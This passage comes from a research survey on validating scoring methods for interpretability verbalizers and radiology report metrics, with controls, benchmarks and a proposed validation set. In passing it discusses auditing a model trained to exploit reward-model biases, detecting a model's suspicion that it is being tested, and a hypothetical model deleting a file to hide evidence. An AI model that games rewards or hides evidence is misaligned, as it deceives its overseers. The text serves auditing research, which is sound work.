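They then trained the verbalizer, but not the target model, on the fantasy facts. A faithful verbalizer should now score zero, because the target model has no information about these people. The LatentQA verbalizer still gave the invented facts 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had been trained on them, so its accuracy hardly depended on what the target model had learned. This is the closest equivalent of an invented earlier scan in a radiology report, since the verbalizer stated facts it could not have obtained from the activation.

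The verbalizer's failure on the shuffled version is better evidence than its zero on the fantasy version. A correct answer on the fantasy version required made-up words that it had not been trained on, but the answers on the shuffled version were all words it could already produce.

The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned them, but the verbalizers read only layers 1 to 15. Linear probes trained on a larger fantasy set averaged only 0.25 on people outside their training data. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would give about 0.10. A probe's score doesn't draw on outside knowledge, so the low average suggests that much of the information wasn't in an easily readable form.

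Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer doesn't solve the problem of shared knowledge. When Ministral was trained to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0.00, compared with 0.79 when Llama read its own.

### Replies to Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used small models and mainly question-answering tasks. They also tested older methods and did not include activation oracles or NLAs, so the results may not carry over to those.

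The best evidence that explanations depend on the activations comes from tests with secrets that don't appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test on copies of four base models, where each copy has its own secret word. A verbalizer made for the base model was applied to three of its copies. All three read the same prompt, but the explanations gave three different answers. A verbalizer that merely rewrote the prompt would have given the same answer each time, so the answers must have come from the activations, which were all that differed.

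A control by Blasi Núñez and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Explanations rarely named another model's secret word, except for generic words such as "book", which appeared in 40% of the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B models with other secrets.

These experiments show that a verbalizer can convey something specific to the target model, but the secrets are common words that the verbalizer already knows. PersonaQA is harder because the verbalizer must report a new connection between a person and a fact. An auditor may need to find a hidden topic, as in the secret-word test, or to discover what a model has learned about a private person, which is closer to PersonaQA.

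The latent-knowledge tests by Bazzani and Mossing point to a different answer, since Qwen3-8B did better on them when given NLA explanations than when given the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with the explanations. An auditor with access to Opus would learn little from these explanations, even if the NLA read the activations correctly.

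The NLA could also outperform the untrained Qwen3-8B in this comparison without finding anything in the activation beyond the text, because its training may have made it better at describing what a text reveals about its author. The same NLA can't take recovered text in place of an activation, but researchers could train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write similar descriptions from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which tested how well several activation-based methods, including NLAs, predicted whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than a baseline that read only the transcript.

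Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five of their tests with known answers. They use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another, especially during training, not to show that NLAs reveal something a reader of the text would miss.

Their audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 version that exploits reward models is stronger evidence. This model had learned of its supposed biases from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents using an NLA found the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the study, although neither the prompts nor the NLA's training texts mentioned it.

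However, the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out this latent knowledge. That is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it doesn't establish that the model was thinking about the study at the moment the explanation describes. One could check by giving activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which never read the documents, to the same NLA. If the NLA still named the study, the name would be coming from its own weights.

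### A minimal set of controls for activations

No source prescribes the following set of controls, but each has a precedent in one of the two fields. Researchers would score each control the same way as the verbalizer's output and publish both results.

| Control | What to score | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | the answer of a model that reads the text but no activation | the test needs no privileged information |
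| Swapped activation | the verbalizer's output for the wrong activation | the verbalizer says such things whatever it receives |
| Generic text | one fixed explanation for every activation | the score rewards statements that are true of most activations |
| Empty text | no explanation at all | the score favours silence, or the software mishandles it |

The input-only control should use at least two readers. The model the verbalizer started from gives the fairest comparison, and the strongest available model shows whether an auditor needs the explanation. Both should be allowed to write answers as long as the verbalizer's, and preferably be told that length, to avoid the 20-token problem in PersonaQA.

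The difficulty of the swapped-activation test depends on the replacement. If the replacement comes from an unrelated text, the verbalizer can pass just by getting the topic right. A replacement from a similar text makes the test harder. The best choice is often an activation from a different model that processed the same text, as in the secret-word experiments. Li and colleagues suggest a related design, collecting questions that the target model and the verbalizer would answer differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target model's activation, it is probably using the target model's knowledge.

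Researchers can build the generic text from the statements that occur most often in a verbalizer's explanations, much as Corbière and colleagues built the normal template. FVE already has a similar baseline, the average activation, which scores 0. A judge's accuracy score has no such zero point. If 40% of a verbalizer's claims are true, that may be impressive or worthless, depending on what percentage of the generic text's claims would also be true.

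Evaluators need to decide how to score an empty explanation before the test begins. If it gets the lowest possible score, a false accusation of deception can't score lower than saying nothing.

Both controls are needed because a verbalizer can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a verbalizer and the input-only model are each right 64% of the time, and the verbalizer falls to 10% with swapped activations. The verbalizer is clearly using the activation, but the researcher learns nothing from it that isn't in the text. Now suppose another verbalizer is right 40% of the time, the input-only model 5%, and the verbalizer with swapped activations 38%. Almost all of this verbalizer's success comes from giving the same common answers to every activation, even though the comparison with the input-only model makes it appear to reveal something that isn't in the text.

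## How is a scoring method itself tested?

Radiology researchers usually test a metric against experts before they trust it. Radiologists count the errors in a set of candidate reports, and the researchers check whether the metric ranks the reports the same way. For several years, researchers relied mainly on the ReXVal dataset for this. It has only 200 candidates, all taken from other patients' reports, so researchers have since built datasets that include longer reports and the output of actual report-generation models.

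### Three newer benchmarks

RadEvalExpert, the expert-labeled set that accompanies *RadEval*, has three candidate reports for each of its 208 references. The candidates come from CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a third generator, and are findings sections for 148 references and impressions for the other 60. The radiologists used ReXVal's six error types and added a seventh for garbled writing. With three candidates per reference, researchers can compare reports on the same patient. RadEvalX, another expert-labeled set, doesn't allow this because it has only one candidate for each of its 100 reports, as Huang and colleagues point out.

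Baharoon and colleagues built RadPref to measure radiologists' overall preference, since they don't weigh all errors equally. Three chest radiologists rated each candidate report from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). The *CRIMSON* paper describes several sources of candidates, including randomly chosen reports. But Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released data consists of one report by MedGemma and one by a GPT model. If the radiologists usually preferred the same model, a metric could do well just by recognizing that model's style.

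The third benchmark, MetricEval-BodyCT, covers CT reports, which are longer than X-ray reports and contain more measurements. Corbière and colleagues took 100 studies, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three candidates from each reference report. For each candidate, the model rewrote the report in a new style and inserted zero to seven errors, all meant to be clinically significant. A study's three candidates share one style and have similar lengths, so they differ mainly in content, and a candidate's word count is almost uncorrelated with its number of errors (τ_b = 0.02, against 0.59 on ReXVal).

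Two of four radiologists read each candidate independently, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. They logged the type, severity and line of every error and ranked the three candidates. In 600 readings they logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were false findings, 14% concerned certainty and 9% were omissions. These entries, rather than the model's plan, are the standard for testing metrics.

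The plan is still useful for checking the radiologists. The model inserted 1,072 errors, or 3.6 per candidate, and the radiologists logged 2.6 per reading. They logged only 3 errors in 32 readings of the candidates that had none, so they rarely reported an error that wasn't there. But they apparently missed about a quarter of the inserted errors or didn't consider them errors.

Edited copies are also much better than most generated reports. The candidate reports correctly convey 90% of the critical and urgent findings in MetricEval-BodyCT but only 20% in RadEvalExpert, according to RadMatch. A metric that can spot two wrong details in an otherwise good report may not be able to rank three poor reports.

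### How far radiologists agree

The two radiologists' total error counts on MetricEval-BodyCT agreed at a τ_b of 0.69, but their counts of significant errors agreed at only 0.40. They rated just 29% of the logged errors significant, although every error the model inserted was meant to be significant. They rated 71% of the false findings insignificant. A false finding can be harmless, for example if it describes a simple cyst that needs no follow-up.

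Part of the low agreement may be a statistical effect of small error counts. The radiologists found an average of 0.77 significant errors per report, so many reports must have had none or one, and changing a single judgment could change how they rank. On RadPref, where the average was 1.36, agreement was 0.77 on significant errors and 0.89 on all errors. For RadEvalExpert, Corbière and colleagues list no figure for agreement between experts, so metrics can't be compared with it.

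Agreement also depends on the type of error. On MetricEval-BodyCT it was 0.82 for false findings and for measurements, but 0.59 for certainty and 0.58 for severity. A total can hide such differences. The six radiologists in ReXVal agree well on the total number of errors, but *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) correlated their counts separately for each error type and severity and found average correlations from −0.06 to 0.55. Rare errors would lower these correlations, since most of the counts are then zero. Even so, ReXVal is weak evidence that a metric can detect a particular type of error.

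Agreement was also low when Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists check reports against the X-rays. The reliability of one radiologist's error count was 0.21, where 1 means that all the variation between counts reflects real differences between reports. The task was probably harder than comparing two texts, because the radiologists could also disagree about what the image shows.

Averaging several readers helps. If one reader has reliability r, the average of k readers has

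reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For two readers this gives 0.42/1.21 ≈ 0.35, the value the study reports. Reaching 0.80 would take about fifteen radiologists.

### What "expert level" means

RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists' significant-error counts on MetricEval-BodyCT was 0.45, slightly above the 0.40 between the radiologists themselves. Corbière and colleagues describe this as reaching inter-expert agreement. RadMatch therefore predicts one radiologist's count about as well as another radiologist does, which is a modest achievement when radiologists agree so little.

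Agreement between radiologists is not an upper limit for a metric, because a perfect metric would agree with each radiologist more than they agree with each other. Suppose each radiologist's count is the true number of errors plus an independent mistake, and two radiologists' counts correlate at r. A metric that always gave the true number would correlate with each radiologist at √r, which is about 0.63 for r = 0.40. A metric that correlates with each radiologist at 0.40 would correlate with the truth at 0.40/0.63 ≈ 0.63. Kendall's τ_b doesn't follow this formula exactly, so these numbers are only illustrative.

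It is also easiest to claim that a metric performs at expert level where experts agree least. On all errors, the radiologists agreed at 0.69, but RadMatch reached only 0.53. A metric can also match the experts without identifying any errors. Corbière and colleagues found that the number of inserted errors alone reached 0.70 in predicting the radiologists' totals.

The strength of such claims also depends on whether the metric was compared with one radiologist or with an average of several, because an average contains less noise. For example, RadRef's agreement on omissions was measured against the mean of two readers, whereas the readers were compared with each other. This favours RadRef, but its agreement was still lower than the agreement between the readers.

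### Changing the judge

A score from a language-model judge depends on the model as well as the method. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models. Six of them, some open and some proprietary, agreed with radiologists about equally well, at 0.79 to 0.82 on ReXVal and 0.51 to 0.53 on RadEvalExpert. A seventh was slightly worse on ReXVal. The eighth, MedGemma 1.5 4B, reached only 0.38 on RadEvalExpert and 0.17 on the significant errors of MetricEval-BodyCT. This small model often failed to produce a valid list of matches. When that happens, the software treats leftover findings as unmatched, which probably explains why MedGemma counted 11 errors per CT report while the other models counted 2 to 3.

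Judges that rank reports equally well can still give different error counts. On the same RadEvalExpert reports, GPT-4.1 counted 2.63 significant errors per report and GPT-6 Astra counted 2.16, or 18% fewer. This difference is as large as the relative gap between the best chest X-ray generator and the fixed normal template on MIMIC-CXR. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a generator could mistake the drop in errors for an improvement in the generator.

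Variation between runs of the same judge matters less. Over four runs with the same model and hardware, RadMatch's count stayed the same for 99.5% of the pairs in both ReXVal and RadEvalExpert, and for 76% in MetricEval-BodyCT. Using different hardware or processing more reports at once changed the count for up to 26% of pairs, but shifted agreement with radiologists by at most 0.017.

Tuning a judge's prompt on the same benchmark used to test it can also make agreement look better than it is. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) uses two datasets, one of them from *RadEval*, and notes that neither has a separate development set. For the prompt-selection experiment, the researchers therefore split each test set in half, chose the prompt on one half and measured agreement on the other.

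### Reports from other hospitals

A metric that works on one hospital's reports may fail on another's. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested seven metrics on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The Taiwanese reports use abbreviations such as "Rt" for "right", and the machine-translated German ones contain odd words such as "delineable".

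GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then changed a few lines of the rewrite to make a candidate. The researchers scored every candidate against both the original report and the rewrite. These two references should have the same medical content, so a good metric should give nearly the same score with either one. Six metrics, including BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, gave significantly better scores at every hospital when the reference matched the candidate's style. The exception was a version of FineRadScore that uses GPT-4 to count the lines needing correction.

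Two physicians also counted the candidates' errors. The table gives the range of rank correlations with their counts across the six hospitals. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Metric | Original reference | Rewritten reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.27 to 0.21 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| CheXbert similarity | −0.06 to 0.45 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
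| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

Only FineRadScore had a positive correlation at all six hospitals. Matching the reports' styles improved that correlation at five of them, so rewriting both reports in one style before scoring might help even a good judge.

The differences between hospitals are less certain than they look. With 40 reports, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so a value of −0.06 is compatible with a weak positive correlation. Each physician scored 120 reports, plus ten more to check agreement, so most reports had one reader. Because GPT-4 wrote the candidate reports, a metric that uses GPT-4 may have had an advantage.

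### Controlled edits

Correlations show how a metric behaves on average. Researchers can find out which errors it misses by changing one thing in a report and checking how much the score changes. For *ReEvalMed*, a language model made 400 pairs of original and changed reports, and clinicians checked them. Half the pairs contain a dangerous change, such as a 3 cm mass that becomes 9 cm, and half contain a harmless one, such as "lesion" for "mass". A good metric should score reports with dangerous changes much lower than those with harmless ones.

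| Metric | Average score, dangerous changes | Average score, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

The first three metrics rated the dangerous reports better, and the last two rated the two kinds about the same. However, Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs and often removed it from the harmless ones, so that metrics couldn't give harmless changes a high score just for similar text. This makes the test very hard for any metric that rewards matching text, and it also affects GREEN, which gives credit for every matched finding. The results show that these metrics can fail, but not how often they do so with ordinary reports.

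The same design affects a second test, which used four reports at five levels of severity. Every metric's score rose from the level with trivial errors to the level with one serious error, when it should have fallen.

Other edits test whether a generator could inflate its score. Corbière and colleagues repeated the whole text of each ReXVal candidate report, which raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average but changed RadMatch's error count by only 0.02. Adding three hedged claims of abnormalities raised RadMatch's count by 2.3, as it should.

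Inserted errors are easy to produce, but they can't replace experts' error counts. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) uses 5,416 pairs of reports, half of them with artificial errors, only to test whether a metric can tell altered reports from clean ones. It doesn't calibrate the metric on the number or type of inserted errors, because no radiologist has judged them. The 29% figure from MetricEval-BodyCT suggests that this caution is justified.

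### Graders for explanations of activations

Interpretability researchers have begun to check their graders against human judgments, but on a smaller scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide the best example. They used a grader to find explanations stating that the model suspects it is being tested, and the grader agreed with 97% of two researchers' labels on 186 explanations.

This shows that the grader can identify the content of an explanation, but not that the content is true, because the researchers and the grader read the same text and nobody could observe the model's belief. If an explanation mentioned a suspicion the model didn't have, the researchers and the grader would both correctly label it as mentioning one. The equivalent in radiology would be to check that a program can recognize the word "pneumothorax" in a report, without checking whether the X-ray shows one.

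Even as a test of reading, 97% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 186 explanations mentioned a test. If only 5% did, a grader that always answered "no" would agree with 95% of the labels. Precision and recall on the flagged explanations would be more informative.

The other graders in the NLA paper have weaker support. One grades reports by AI agents that were auditing a model. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports themselves, adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs, and then kept the instructions fixed for all the runs. Agreement on those 22 reports is not an independent test, because the researchers used the same reports to adjust the instructions. A prompt chosen on a benchmark needs to be tested on new data for the same reason. The paper says only that the judge that checks claims against the input text is generally reliable and sometimes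 miscategorizes.

### A validation set that could be built now

The design proposed below combines methods from both fields. It would test scoring methods for explanations, such as judges, probes and reconstruction scores, on cases where part of the truth is known.

Researchers would start with copies of one model and train a different fact into each, such as a secret word, a hidden goal or details about an invented person. One copy would get no fact. For every activation in the set, they would use a probe to confirm that the fact is present at that layer and token. If the fact were absent, an explanation that leaves it out might be correct.

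For each activation, they would then write several explanations in the style of a verbalizer, using only statements they know to be true or false. Suppose the secret word is "snow" and a user has asked in English for a hint. A base explanation could state these facts, and each of the others would change one thing.

| Version | Change | Planned error |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | none |
| B | the same statements in other words | none |
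| C | "the user writes in French" | contradicts the input, routine |
| D | leaves out the secret word | omission, critical |
| E | "the secret word is rain" | contradicts the planted fact, critical |

All five should be about the same length. A good score should rank A and B above C, and C above D and E, which gives eight pairs with a known order. Another version could replace "snow" with "a common noun" to test whether the score rewards statements that are true but useless.

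Denamganaï also compared altered explanations of one activation, but had to assume that the unaltered ones were true. Here the researchers would know which explanations are true. They would hide the planted facts from the scoring method, since an auditor wouldn't have them either. A judge that sees only the input text would probably mark "snow" as unsupported, and the researchers could use the set to catch that mistake.

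With 100 activations there would be 800 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a scoring method that performed at chance would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points around 50%. Pairs from the same activation are not independent, so the margin could be as large as about 10 points. Detecting small differences between two scoring methods would therefore require a larger set.

The planned severities would need checking too. At least two people who audit models should read each version and log the errors and their severity. They should have the input and the planted fact as their reference, but not see the plan. Researchers should publish how well these readers agree before anyone calls a score expert-level. They should also reserve part of the set for choosing prompts, try several judges, and repeat the test with explanations in the style of a different verbalizer, as *ReXamine-Global*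 did with hospitals.

Such a set would test only a narrow range of errors, because these versions each contain one false statement, while a real verbalizer's explanation can contain many. The set should therefore include real explanations too. Researchers could score those only on the statements they can check against the input or the planted fact.

Facts that researchers train into a model may also be easier to read than beliefs the model forms by itself. A scoring method could pass every test about "snow" and still fail to determine whether a model deleted a file to hide evidence or to tidy up. Nobody planted that motive, so the set would contain no correct answer for it. The set also couldn't show whether an explanation left out something that researchers didn't know was in the activation.
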